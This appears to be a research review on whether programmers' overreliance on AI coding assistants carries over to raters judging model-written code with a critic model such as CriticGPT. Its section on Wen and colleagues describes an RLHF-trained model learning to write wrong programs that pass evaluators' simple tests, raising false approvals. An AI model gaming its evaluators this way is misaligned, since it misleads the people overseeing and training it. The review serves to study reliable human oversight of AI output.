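# Do findings on programmers' overreliance on AI carry over to raters who judge model-written code with a critic model?

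## Two settings for checking AI-written code, and three errors of overreliance

Overreliance on AI means relying on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. A person who overrelies accepts a wrong answer or hands over a decision they should have made themselves. Researchers first studied this in pilots and clinicians who used automatic warnings, and later in programmers who use programming assistants, which are AI systems that write or complete code, usually inside the code editor. Studies have found that these programmers accept flawed code and are more confident in it than they should be.

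A second group of people checks model-written code to produce training data. AI companies pay these raters to judge what their models produce. Some raters work with a critic, a model that reads a task and an answer and writes comments on possible problems in the answer. Like the programmers, these raters know some Python and have an AI system's output to go by when they check code they did not write. Whether a finding about programmers also applies to raters depends on the finding, because "overreliance" covers several errors that do not all bias a person's judgement in the same direction.

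### A developer with an assistant, a rater with a critic

A developer who wants to build something types a request, or just the first line of a function, and the AI assistant returns code. The developer reads it, perhaps runs it, and then keeps it, changes it, or throws it away and asks again. Any code they keep, changed or not, becomes part of their program.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) tested this in an experiment, reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* Their 47 participants, two thirds of them undergraduates, solved small security-related tasks in a purpose-built editor. For 33 of them, the editor included an assistant in a second pane, OpenAI's Codex, now several generations behind current models. They could query it freely and copy what they liked into their solution. The other 14 worked without it. All participants could run their code and search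 the web, had at most two hours, and received a $30 gift card. The researchers logged each copy from the assistant's pane into the main editor as an acceptance, and later graded the finished code for security. The group with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks analysed.

A rater judges code that a model has already written and has no software of their own to build. They receive the original request and the model's answer. In critique-assisted evaluation, they also receive a critique, which is a set of comments from the critic model, each attached to a quoted stretch of the code. The rater reads the material, tests what they can, and submits a score or a written critique of their own.

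The best-documented case is CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built on GPT-4. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) recruited contractors from the pool that also rated answers for ChatGPT's training. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes to review one answer. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline a task. The researchers pre-filled the contractor's form with the critic's comments, which stayed in the critique unless the contractor reworded or deleted them. Contractors could also add comments of their own. Critiques written with this help were more comprehensive than those by contractors working alone, but also contained more comments about problems that were not there.

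A rater's verdict, unlike a developer's, is used to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters score or rank several answers to the same request. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the company then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI trained CriticGPT the same way, using critiques instead of answers. The method relies on people usually finding it easier and faster to judge an answer than to write an ideal one. McAleese and colleagues expect that, as models improve, even experienced people will fail to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Training will then reward whatever looks correct, a problem that a critic is meant to postpone.

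A developer's mistake leaves a flaw in one program, while a rater's mistake slightly affects the training of a model that many people use. Scattered mistakes by raters partly cancel out, but shared mistakes don't, and a critic that shows its comments to every rater could plausibly cause shared mistakes. McAleese and colleagues worry that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the ratings could make the trained model worse. They did not test this by training an assistant on critique-assisted ratings because it would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs gives better training data.

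### Three errors under one name

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. Their example is a programmer who accepts code with security holes despite knowing enough to act differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice.

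Both definitions work well when it is clear what the advice is. In the editor, the advice is the code. A rater with a critic sees two pieces of model output, the code and the comments on it, and either can be right where the other is wrong. The rater may well also take the lack of a comment on some code as advice. Accepting incorrect advice can therefore mean any of three errors.

- A false approval is judging flawed code to be sound.
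- An accepted false claim is keeping or acting on a critic's comment about a problem that does not exist.
- An omission error is missing a real flaw that the AI review did not mention and that the person would have found alone.

The last term is old. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid did not detect it, and a commission error when they wrongly follow an aid's directive. By this definition, accepting a false claim is a commission error, and so is a developer's false approval of an assistant's code.

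The three errors can overlap. A false approval can have any cause, so a rater who has never seen a critic can make one. The term "omission error" covers both a missed flaw and the reason it was missed. If that flaw was the only one in the code, the verdict is both an omission error and a false approval.

Suppose each person needs a certain amount of evidence before calling a piece of code faulty. A developer who trusts the assistant that wrote the code needs more evidence and becomes too lenient. A rater who trusts a critic's complaint needs less evidence to fault the line in question and becomes too harsh. If the rater also trusts the absence of complaints about the rest of the code, they need more evidence to fault it and become too lenient there.

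Research on alarm systems has long distinguished the last two. Following an alarm is called compliance, and holding back when there is no alarm is called reliance (a narrower sense than the everyday one). *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports an experiment that measured both. The experimenters estimated each participant's cut-off for raising an alarm, first without any system, then separately for when the system showed a red cue and when it showed a green one. The shifts from the unaided cut-off measured compliance and reliance. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends the two concepts because they describe observable behaviour without assuming that trust causes it.

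A rater can therefore be both too harsh and too lenient about the same twenty lines of code, marking down a sound line because of a false comment from the critic and missing a fault just below it. A single overall score would show neither error, since the two partly cancel. The advice "Don't trust the AI so much" also has one meaning for a developer but two for a rater. A rater who takes it as a warning about the code will be more inclined to believe the critic's complaints. A rater who takes it as a warning about the critic will fall back on their own reading and miss faults that the critic was supposed to help them catch.

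The errors also differ in how much work it takes to avoid them. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) study language models that audit C and C++ functions with notes from an analysis tool. The auditor can refute a false alarm, a note that a safety check is missing, by finding the check, but refuting a false reassurance, a note that the check is present, requires establishing that there is none anywhere that matters. When Liu and Gao planted false notes of both kinds, the false reassurances significantly lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities in five of eleven model configurations, by 11 to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. One of the models disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false reassurances in its ordinary audits, but refuted both kinds about equally often when the researchers had it check each claim in a separate step.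 At least for that model, most of the difference seems to come from whether it checked the claims.

These auditors were models, not people, and a critic that makes no comment has not explicitly reassured anyone. But the point about effort ought to hold for any reader of code. False complaints should be easy to refute only when they claim that a check is missing. No line of code settles a complaint that a design choice "could lead to" trouble.

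### What the person would have done alone

A wrong verdict from someone who had AI help is not yet evidence of overreliance. They might have been wrong anyway.

An experiment from medicine shows how much it matters to measure errors without the aid as well. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students prescribe medicines in a simulated system. Each scenario contained one real prescribing error. In some scenarios the system gave correct alerts. In others it failed to flag the real error and raised a false alert about a harmless medicine, and in the control scenarios it gave no alerts. Students missed the real error in 77.8% of scenarios with the faulty alerts and in 49.1% with no alerts. The faulty system therefore accounts for only 28.7 percentage points, and close to two thirds of the misses would presumably have happened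 without it. By contrast, students withheld a safe medicine in 64.3% of the scenarios with a false alert and in 7.4% of the control scenarios, so the false alert accounts for nearly all of those errors.

In this design, every scenario with a missing alert also had a false one, so the students may have missed more errors because they trusted the system to flag them all, or because they spent their attention on the falsely flagged medicine. A critique with one false comment and one omission creates the same ambiguity.

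To assign blame case by case, a researcher needs to know what each person thought before they saw the AI's output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two measures built on that idea:

- relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stayed with their own answer;
- relative AI-reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person went over to the AI's answer.

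Ideally both equal 1. A low value of the first indicates overreliance. Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start count towards neither, because agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. If a rater already thinks a flawed piece of code is fine and the critic has no comments on it, the resulting false approval doesn't show whether the critic influenced the rater.

These measures are awkward to use for code for two reasons. A developer who asks an assistant for a function usually has no first answer of their own to compare it with. Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour under study. Liu and Gao cite earlier experiments in which people overrelied on AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. The usual alternative, used by both Perry and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues, is a separate group that works without AI. This gives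 a difference between two rates, which can establish that omission errors occurred. It can't identify individual omission errors, because it doesn't show which of the people who got it wrong would have got it right alone.

### One task that appears in both literatures

Perry and colleagues asked their participants for a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but does not give access to anything outside the directory "/safedir". McAleese and colleagues reused the task. They had GPT-4 write a solution and ran CriticGPT on it. Cut down to its working parts, and with simpler names, the solution comes to this:

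```python
full = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError
return open(full, "r")
```

The first line makes the path absolute and resolves any "..", which means "one directory up", so "/safedir/../etc/passwd" becomes "/etc/passwd". The second line compares characters to check whether the result begins with "/safedir". "/etc/passwd" does not, so the function refuses it. Anyone who tests the function with one file inside the directory and one outside will see the right behaviour both times.

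Two kinds of path still get through. "/safedir-old/keys.txt" begins with the right eight characters but lies in a different directory. "/safedir/notes" may be a symbolic link, a file system entry that points to a file somewhere else. Its name passes the test, and open() then follows the link out of the directory. Perry and colleagues counted a solution as secure only if it stopped both the two-dots trick and symbolic links, so this one is at best partially secure by their standard. The assistant in their study often produced a cruder check, which tested how the path begins without tidying it first. One participant first got a function that opens a file, then added the instruction about "/safedir" to the request, received a version with a "starts with" test, and kept it.

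CriticGPT's first comment, on the startswith() line, is correct and covers both symbolic links and similarly named directories. A later comment is about the "r" in the last line, which opens the file for reading only. According to this comment, read-only mode ignores possible needs to write and could create "unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". The task did not call for write access, and read-only is the more cautious choice. McAleese and colleagues write under the sample that the critic overstates the severity of other issues in the code. They do not specify which comments they mean, but the one about read-only mode is the clearest candidate.

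The correct comment also needs checking. It recommends comparing the two absolute paths with commonpath(). The documentation of Python's *os.path* module supports part of this remedy. It warns that finding a common path prefix one character at a time is not secure, and it refers readers to commonpath(), which compares whole directory names. With that change, "/safedir-old" no longer gets through, but symbolic links still do, because abspath() only rewrites the text of the path. Resolving links requires realpath(), which the comment does not mention. The comment names symbolic links as a danger, but the specific fix it recommends does not address them, and its other suggestion is only a vague "more robust method".

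All three errors can happen here. A developer who tries the two obvious paths, sees that both work as expected and keeps the code has made a false approval. A rater without a critic can make the same error and give the code full marks. A false approval can also happen one round later, when the model submits a version with commonpath() and abspath() and the rater passes it, remembering that a critic recommended exactly that.

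A rater who leaves the read-only comment in the pre-filled critique, and marks the code down for it, has accepted a false claim. If enough raters did this, training would nudge the model towards opening files with write access that nobody requested, which is worse than what it did before. The comment also shows that false claims and nitpicks can overlap. McAleese and colleagues had contractors record nitpicks and fake problems separately, but this comment contains some of each. The point that some callers might want to write to the file is a nitpick, because it is true but irrelevant. Only the suggestion that read-only mode creates a vulnerability is a false claim in the strict sense.

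An omission error would require a different critique, one that covered read-only mode and the error messages but left out startswith(). The error occurs if a rater who would normally have thought of symbolic links deals with the critic's comments and submits the form without considering them. Another rater who has never heard of symbolic links might submit an identical form, but the critic would have made no difference to it. Perry and colleagues observed that participants who solved this task securely tended either to know already that a path has to be brought into canonical form or to learn it from a web search, and that people with an assistant may have been less likely to search. In that case, the omitted step is the web search the person would have done alone.

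### What it means for a finding to carry over

A finding can transfer from developers to raters in its direction, its size or its cause.

The weakest claim is that the direction of the effect transfers, so that if an assistant makes developers let more flaws through, a critic makes raters let more flaws through. A stronger claim is that the size transfers too. On the "/safedir" task, for instance, 12% of the participants with an assistant wrote a secure solution, against 29% of those without, so we would expect a gap of about that width among raters. A result from 47 people and a model that is now old is weak support for this claim, but anyone who wants to know how many bad labels will end up in the training data needs the size. Transfer of cause means that the same mechanism is at work in both settings, for example that people skip a search because they already have an answer. Anyone who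 wants to borrow a remedy needs the cause to transfer, because a remedy acts on a mechanism.

The cause of an error and its direction can each carry over from developers to raters without the other. Developers and raters might both approve flawed code for different reasons, the developers to get on with their project and the raters to get on to the next task. The opposite case, in which the cause is the same but the direction is reversed, is more interesting for critics. Uncritical trust in whatever a model has written makes a developer too lenient about the code, but it makes a rater too harsh when the model is a critic listing complaints.

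The case for expecting transfer can be set out as an argument:

1. Developers and raters are the same kind of person, namely programmers with some experience who are not experts in every library that they meet.
2. They look at the same kind of material: short, self-contained pieces of model-written code that look competent whether or not they are.
3. Checking that material properly costs both of them the same kind of effort. They have to read closely, run the code and look things up.
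4. Therefore they make the same errors.

The first premise is roughly true. McAleese and colleagues' contractors had a median of five years of Python experience, and 62% of Perry and colleagues' participants had programmed for five years or less, though many of these participants were still students. Both groups had gaps in their knowledge. One of Perry and colleagues' participants trusted the assistant with JavaScript because they knew little of it themselves, and McAleese and colleagues saw contractors miss bugs because they were unfamiliar with a particular library. The second premise held better in 2023 and 2024 than it does now. McAleese and colleagues noted that their snippets were short, did not span several files, and did not resemble the work they expected from future agents. The third premise seems right, and it probably matters most. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that when a task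 demands more time and attention than people have, they may rely on the model's output without verifying it.

The conclusion is too strong even if we grant all three premises. They support only the claim that both groups' errors share a cause, the temptation to rely on something easier than a full check. They don't establish what each group relies on instead. Developers rely mostly on how the code looks, while raters may rely on that, on the critic's comments or on the lack of comments. The kind of error a rater makes depends on which of these they rely on.

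The premises also omit much of what governs reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues sort the influences into how correct people think the model is, how correct they think they are, and what they stand to gain or lose by the outcome. The argument mainly concerns the second. Five differences between the settings bear on the other two, and each could invalidate the inference from the premises to the conclusion. The first is incentives, since a developer wants a program that works, while a rater wants to be paid and to keep the job. The second is ownership, because the developer may have to repair the code next month and the rater will probably never see it again. The third is time, including whether the person has a chance to run the code. The fourth is task framing. A developer checks code in passing while building something, whereas a rater has instructions to judge it or search it for bugs, which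 could make them more alert to real flaws and also more willing to believe in imaginary ones. The fifth is the base rate of flaws, the share of the code under review that contains one. In both of McAleese and colleagues' main evaluation sets, every answer had a known bug, so a rater who suspected the code was always right to do so. If most of the code were sound, the same suspicion would lead raters to regularly accept false claims of bugs.

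## Approving flawed code: what studies of programmers and unassisted raters found

Studies of programmers and studies of raters are most comparable on false approvals, but even there they record different things. Researchers have graded programmers' finished programs, counted the suggestions they accepted, asked how sure they were, and tested what they had learned. Most of these measurements are only indirectly related to a rater's verdict.

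### Finished code with and without an assistant

Perry and colleagues built their tasks around mistakes that can leave the code working. Besides the "/safedir" function, participants wrote code to encrypt and decrypt text, to sign a message with a given key, to add a row to a database, and to write out a number with commas in the language C. The shares of participants who wrote a fully secure solution were:

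| Task | With assistant (33 people) | Without (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 21% | 43% |
| Signing | 3% | 21% |
| "/safedir" | 12% | 29% |
| Database | 36% | 50% |
| Number formatting in C | 21% | 14% |

On the signing task, one of the 33 people with the assistant wrote a secure solution, against three of the 14 without it, and each person in the smaller group accounts for seven percentage points. Some specific mistakes separated the groups more clearly. On the database task, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, in which text typed by a user can run as a database command, against 7% of those without. On the encryption task, those with the assistant more often used ciphers that are trivial to break. But when the researchers fitted a regression that allowed for security classes, student status and years of programming, no single task showed a significant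 difference between the groups after correction for multiple tests. Over all the tasks together, the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The results fairly consistently favor the group without the assistant, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

A year earlier, *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) had looked for the same effect and found little of it. The 58 participants, nearly all students, had two weeks to complete an eleven-function shopping-list program in C. Half received suggestions from an OpenAI model as grey text at the cursor, and half worked without them. Three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and marked the security bugs. They called a bug severe if its type was on a published list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses.

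Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to check whether they could rule out an increase in security bugs of more than 10% in the assisted group, a margin they set in advance. For severe bugs per line of code, they could when they counted every function that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not when they counted only functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). The measured difference was smaller than 10%, and its direction depended on the unit. The assisted group had fewer severe bugs per line of code but slightly more per compiling function, 2.21 against 2.09. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024) misreads these statistics when it summarises the result as 10% more security bugs in the assisted group.

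The most likely reason one team found harm and the other did not is that their tasks led to different kinds of mistakes, though other differences in design could also explain it. Perry and colleagues' tasks depend on knowledge that people with an assistant may not stop to look up, such as which library signs messages safely. The bugs in the other team's shopping list were mostly forgotten checks on pointers and text lengths. Students without suggestions already made about two severe bugs per function, which left less room for an assistant to make things worse. Perry and colleagues' own task in C fits this explanation, since it was the only one on which the assistant did no visible harm to security.

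The studies also differed in how much code participants received at once. Perry and colleagues' participants often got a whole function back, while Sandoval and colleagues capped each suggestion at 64 tokens, or roughly 250 characters. Checking a few lines in the middle of one's own function may be easier than auditing a finished one. Finally, 105 people signed up for the shopping-list study, but only 58 handed in code to analyse. If the students who gave up would have relied most on the suggestions, the result looks better than it should. With samples this small, the two experiments may not conflict at all.

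### Why similar code does not mean careful checking

Neither experiment measures false approvals directly. Leaving aside edits that introduce new flaws, an assistant makes the finished code worse only if the share of its suggestions with a flaw the programmer misses is greater than the share of the programmer's own code that would have been flawed. If 40% of suggestions are flawed and the programmer misses half of these flaws, 20% of the accepted code is flawed. A programmer whose own code is flawed 20% of the time would produce the same result alone, so the experiment would find no effect of the assistant even though half the flawed suggestions got through.

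Something similar seems to have happened in the shopping-list study. Sandoval and colleagues traced the origin of 564 bugs in the assisted students' files. The students had typed 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the bugs, while suggestions supplied about 34% of the code and about 36% of the bugs. Suggested code therefore ended up about as buggy as typed code. One second-year student accepted a complete suggestion for turning a list item into text and handed it in unchanged. It passed the basic tests, but it copied the item's name into a fixed space without limiting its length, so a long name would overwrite neighbouring memory. This false approval did not make the assisted group look worse, because students without suggestions made the same mistake about as often.

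One of the bugs involves storing the address of an item's name instead of a copy of the name, which goes wrong if another part of the program later frees that memory. Sandoval and colleagues list 24 assisted students whose final files contained this bug. Their counts add up to 230 suggestions with the bug, of which the students accepted 53. One student saw it 69 times and accepted it five times. The students rejected more than three quarters of these suggestions, but they must have rejected most of them for reasons other than the bug, because all 24 handed it in anyway and a few had typed it without accepting any suggestion that contained it.

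A rater writes no code, so *w* drops out and only *m*, the share of flaws that get past the person, matters. The shopping-list result therefore offers little reassurance about raters, because programmers with a high *m* can still produce assisted code no worse than what they would write alone. Perry and colleagues' result isn't an estimate of *m* either, but it suggests that on tasks with a hidden security trap, people let through enough of the assistant's flaws to produce worse code than they would have alone.

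Both experiments also used versions of Codex that are now obsolete. Perry and colleagues used codex-davinci-002, and Sandoval and colleagues chose the weaker code-cushman-001 because it was fast. The share *a* depends on the model, so the sizes of both effects are out of date. The share *m* depends partly on the person, so it may have changed less. Any change is not necessarily an improvement, because a stronger model's remaining flaws could well be harder to see.

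### Accepting a suggestion is not approving it

Companies can log which AI suggestions their developers accept, but acceptance may not be a good measure of trust, let alone of overreliance. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed about 66,000 logged interactions of 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company over six months. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network was right 92% of the time.

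None of the network's twelve inputs describes the suggested code. Eleven summarise the recent history of the developer or the project, such as how often the developer accepted earlier suggestions and the usual time between them. The twelfth, the editor version, was the most informative. Accuracy on the balanced set fell by about ten percentage points without it, and by about four without the developer's past acceptance rate. Jiang and colleagues also compared the length of accepted and rejected suggestions and their similarity to the code above them, and found no meaningful difference in either.

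The logs do not record whether a suggestion was correct, so they cannot show how many acceptances were mistakes. Developers reject correct code that isn't what they wanted, and accept flawed code that they mean to repair. Editing after acceptance matters a good deal, since in Perry and colleagues' experiment 87% of the secure solutions differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. A developer who accepts a suggestion claims only that the code is worth having in the file, while a rater who approves a program claims that it is correct. A high acceptance rate in an editor therefore does not predict how often raters will approve flawed code.

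### Confidence, and what people say about their checking

After each task, Perry and colleagues had participants rate how secure they thought their solution was, which is closer to a verdict on the code. The assisted group gave higher ratings on average on every task. Among participants whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 for those with the assistant and 2.0 for those without it. This is the right comparison because it holds the quality of the code roughly fixed, but only two people in the unassisted group had written insecure encryption.

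Within the assisted group, participants who trusted the assistant more tended to write less secure code. On the "/safedir" task, trust in the assistant to write secure code averaged 4.0 among participants whose solutions were insecure and 1.5 among the four whose solutions were secure. Trust did not necessarily cause the errors, because someone who already knows about symbolic links can see that the assistant has ignored them, and will both trust it less and write better code. The copying data suggest that knowledge plays a part. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, while those with it copied 7%.

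Professionals describe themselves as more careful. Between July 2023 and March 2024, Klemmer and colleagues interviewed 27 of them, who had worked in the industry for almost fifteen years on average. On the whole they mistrusted AI suggestions and reported checking them in much the same way as code written by people. This may be true of experienced developers who deal with security, as all of these did at least some of the time. But people may tell an interviewer they are careful whether or not they are, and nobody compared these accounts with the developers' code. If reviewers also miss a lot in human code, checking AI code just as carefully is not a very high standard.

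The finding most likely to hold for raters is that people who lack the relevant knowledge are overconfident. A contractor who has never heard of symbolic links has no reason to doubt a function that ignores them, whether or not they requested the function themselves. The finding that having an assistant increases confidence is harder to apply to raters, because Perry and colleagues' participants rated solutions they had put together themselves, and doing that work may have given them some of their confidence.

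### Effects on learning

Several recent experiments instead measure what people know after working with AI. In an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn a new programming library with or without AI help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the engineers with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster. Screen recordings linked the lower scores to delegating the work, while engineers who used the AI to engage with the material tended to keep what they learned. But the engineers chose how to work, so this contrast may partly reflect differences between the engineers themselves. In another experiment, with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test.

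In a September 2026 experiment, 29 programming students had AI help and 26 worked without it (*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, 2026). On the third task, the students without AI took nearly twice as long (11.4 minutes against 5.9). Right after the session, 85% of them could accurately recall a line of their own submission, compared with 48% of the students with AI. Two days later, 12 of the 29 students with AI could not recall any line, compared with one of the 26 without it.

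Raters probably don't face the same loss. The students and engineers learned less because the AI did work that would otherwise have taught them. Raters don't write the code with or without a critic, and nobody expects them to use the library the following week. Raters who spend months with a critic might slowly lose the habit of searching for bugs themselves, but a quiz after a single session can't show that. The recall results do suggest that some of the students had only skimmed the code they handed in. But reading code is the rater's whole task, so it isn't safe to assume that raters are as inattentive.

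### Judging programs without a critic

In the closest study of raters, nobody had a critic model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked ten students experienced in Python to decide whether model-written programs were correct. The programs were written for algorithmic problems from APPS, a public benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. The students did not see these tests. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had hired twenty people and kept the ten who did not cheat or work carelessly in a training round.

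Wen and colleagues studied what happens to such judgements after a model has been trained to win human approval. They had no large set of human verdicts on programs to train with, so they first ran a pilot to see how evaluators worked. The evaluators mostly wrote a few small tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore used a simple proxy for human approval, rewarding a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, defined as those that the most programs from the untrained model could pass. The evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with this proxy (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49). Agreement between two human evaluators was only slightly higher, at 0.63.

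The researchers then trained a small, seven-billion-parameter coding model to earn this reward. The students judged programs the model wrote before and after the training, without knowing which were which, and no student judged the same problem twice. The training barely improved correctness, but approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, false approvals rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model's programs, but with so few students the result is only just significant (p = 0.049).

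The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. "Overreliance," the term researchers use for programming assistants, is therefore misleading here, because it suggests that the students deferred to the model and skipped the checking. The difference was in the code. Incorrect programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test that a student wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five. One program passed four of a student's tests, which convinced the student that it was certainly correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Students who could not follow the logic relied on their own tests, which the training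 had made the programs more likely to pass.

Students also often looked first for lines that could break in edge cases, such as an index that runs off the end of a list, and this habit failed in the same way. In one problem, the program must decide whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The untrained model's program looked back at the previous two customers without checking that there were two, and a student easily spotted the error. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it contained no such line and passed all five of the student's tests.

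The code can fairly be called deceptive, as long as the word does not imply a plan. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for programs that pass simple tests, and such programs mislead people who rely on simple tests. In a further experiment that supports this reading, they rewarded the model for passing all of the benchmark's tests instead, and correctness improved while false approvals rose much less. A warning to trust the AI less might help someone who defers to it, but it would do little for a student who has already run four tests, unless it leads the student to try a different kind of test.

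The result is limited as evidence about working raters. The model was small even for its time, and the researchers built the proxy from the evaluators' own testing habits. A reward model in ordinary RLHF learns from past ratings and might capture this weakness less accurately. However, in the same paper's question-answering task, false approvals rose by about 24 points with each of two reward models that had learned from human judgements. Even before the model was trained for approval, students whose only job was to judge the code approved 29.6% of its wrong programs, and the study does not show how much of that came from deference, hard problems or lack of time.

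The programmer studies also include small tests that flawed programs can pass. One of Perry and colleagues' participants received message-signing code that lacked an import, fixed it using the error message, wrote tests that passed, and submitted an insecure solution. Another participant's tests in C missed a buffer that was too short to hold the character marking the end of the text. In Sandoval and colleagues' data, functions that passed the basic tests contained about as many severe bugs as functions that merely compiled (2.24 against 2.21 per function in the assisted group, and 2.14 against 2.09 in the unassisted group). Overreliance on passing tests is the best candidate in these studies for a cause that carries over, because developers and raters both take a few passing tests as evidence of more than those tests check.

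In the older experiments, the assistants' insecure code passed because security holes seldom show in normal use. Nobody had trained those assistants to get past their users' tests, whereas Wen and colleagues' programs passed because training had favoured programs that would pass. This difference may already be shrinking, since companies also use RLHF to train newer assistants such as ChatGPT. If the companies' raters relied on a few simple tests, programmers may now be getting code that is better at passing the simple tests they would write themselves.

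## Accepting a critic's false claims: what critique-assisted experiments found

In the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, students judged programs without a critic and approved too many wrong ones. Raters who accept a critic's false claims make the opposite error and see faults that aren't there. Programmers have few chances to make this error, because an assistant mostly gives them code rather than objections. Evidence about it therefore has to come from experiments in which people judged answers with a critic's help.

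### Critiques of summaries

An early experiment of this kind used summaries instead of code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to critique such summaries. Paid labelers read a summary and listed as many different problems as they could find. Each question about a passage had three summaries: one by the model, one by a person trying their best, and one in which the same person had deliberately hidden a flaw. For each summary, one labeler had the model's critiques and another did not.

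Labelers with help saw up to eight of the critic's comments, sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each was. They could click a button to copy a comment into their form and then edit it. They had no time limit.

The assisted labelers found about 50% more problems than the unassisted labelers. Most of the additional problems were minor, but the number of major and critical ones also rose. The assisted labelers took most of their comments from the critic and edited only 15.3% of those. They found something wrong with 78% of the model's own summaries, against 54% for unassisted labelers. They gave the model's summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of seven, compared with 5.6 from unassisted labelers.

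A good critic would have this effect, but so would a bad one whose readers believed all its critiques. To tell the two apart, Saunders and colleagues went back to the people who had written the misleading summaries. These writers had recorded the flaws they planted, so they checked which labelers had found them and judged whether the labelers' other comments were valid.

| Misleading summaries | With critic | Without critic |
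|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 45% | 27% |
| Share of comments judged valid | 71% | 73% |
| Valid comments per summary | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Invalid comments per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | about 0.39 | about 0.23 |

Assisted labelers' comments were about as likely to be valid as unassisted labelers' comments, so there is no sign that the critic lowered anyone's standards. However, because assisted labelers wrote more comments, they also submitted roughly 70% more invalid ones. This is not overreliance when measured per comment, but it may be when measured per summary, which is the closer comparison for raters because they score whole answers.

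The labelers clearly did not accept whatever the critic offered. They used about as many of its comments as unassisted labelers wrote. For the misleading summaries, that was roughly one, though the screen showed up to eight. In a separate test, people found the critic's comments substantially less helpful than human ones, so the labelers were probably picking out the better comments, although the sorting must have helped them do this.

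The check covered only summaries with a planted flaw. No author judged the comments on the honest summaries, although a false claim can do more damage to a good answer. Some of the rise from 54% to 78% could therefore consist of false complaints.

### How the CriticGPT experiment worked

McAleese and colleagues applied the same idea to two sets of flawed code. They used a stronger critic and the experienced Python contractors who also rated ChatGPT's answers.

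For the inserted bugs, contractors edited a model's answer to introduce a subtle flaw, then described the flaw as if they had caught it in code review. They also ran a critic on the altered code and were supposed to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. For the detected bugs, the researchers took answers from ChatGPT's ordinary rating work that an earlier rater had scored low, with a clear explanation of what was wrong. Detected bugs are more natural because a model made them, but they are easier to find, since a person has already found each one, and were on average less severe than the inserted bugs.

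Contractors wrote critiques of this code, either from scratch or starting from a form pre-filled with the critic's comments. Other contractors then judged the critiques. A judge saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing whether a person, a model or both had written them. Nobody judged a critique they had written themselves, a sensible precaution given that contractors tended to overrate their own work. The judge also saw the description of the known bug, and answered these questions on scales from 1 to 7:

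- Did the critique point out the known bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem? (This measured comprehensiveness.)
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one "fake problem", meaning an invented bug?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the other three?

The researchers mostly used the scores to compare critiques of the same code. If one critique scored 1 for comprehensiveness and another scored 2, the second counted as more comprehensive, even if both scores were low. This reduces the noise from some judges being stricter than others.

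### What the critic changed

On the detected bugs, judges preferred assisted critiques to unassisted ones in 60.4% of comparisons, counting a tie as half. The paper's 69% confidence interval is 58.0% to 62.8%. A conventional 95% interval would be about twice as wide but would still exclude 50%.

The critic working alone did about as well. Judges preferred its critiques to those of unassisted contractors in 62.8% of comparisons on the same set and in more than 80% on the inserted bugs. A contractor who submitted every pre-filled form untouched would have scored the same as the critic, so the 60.4% could reflect careful editing or none at all.

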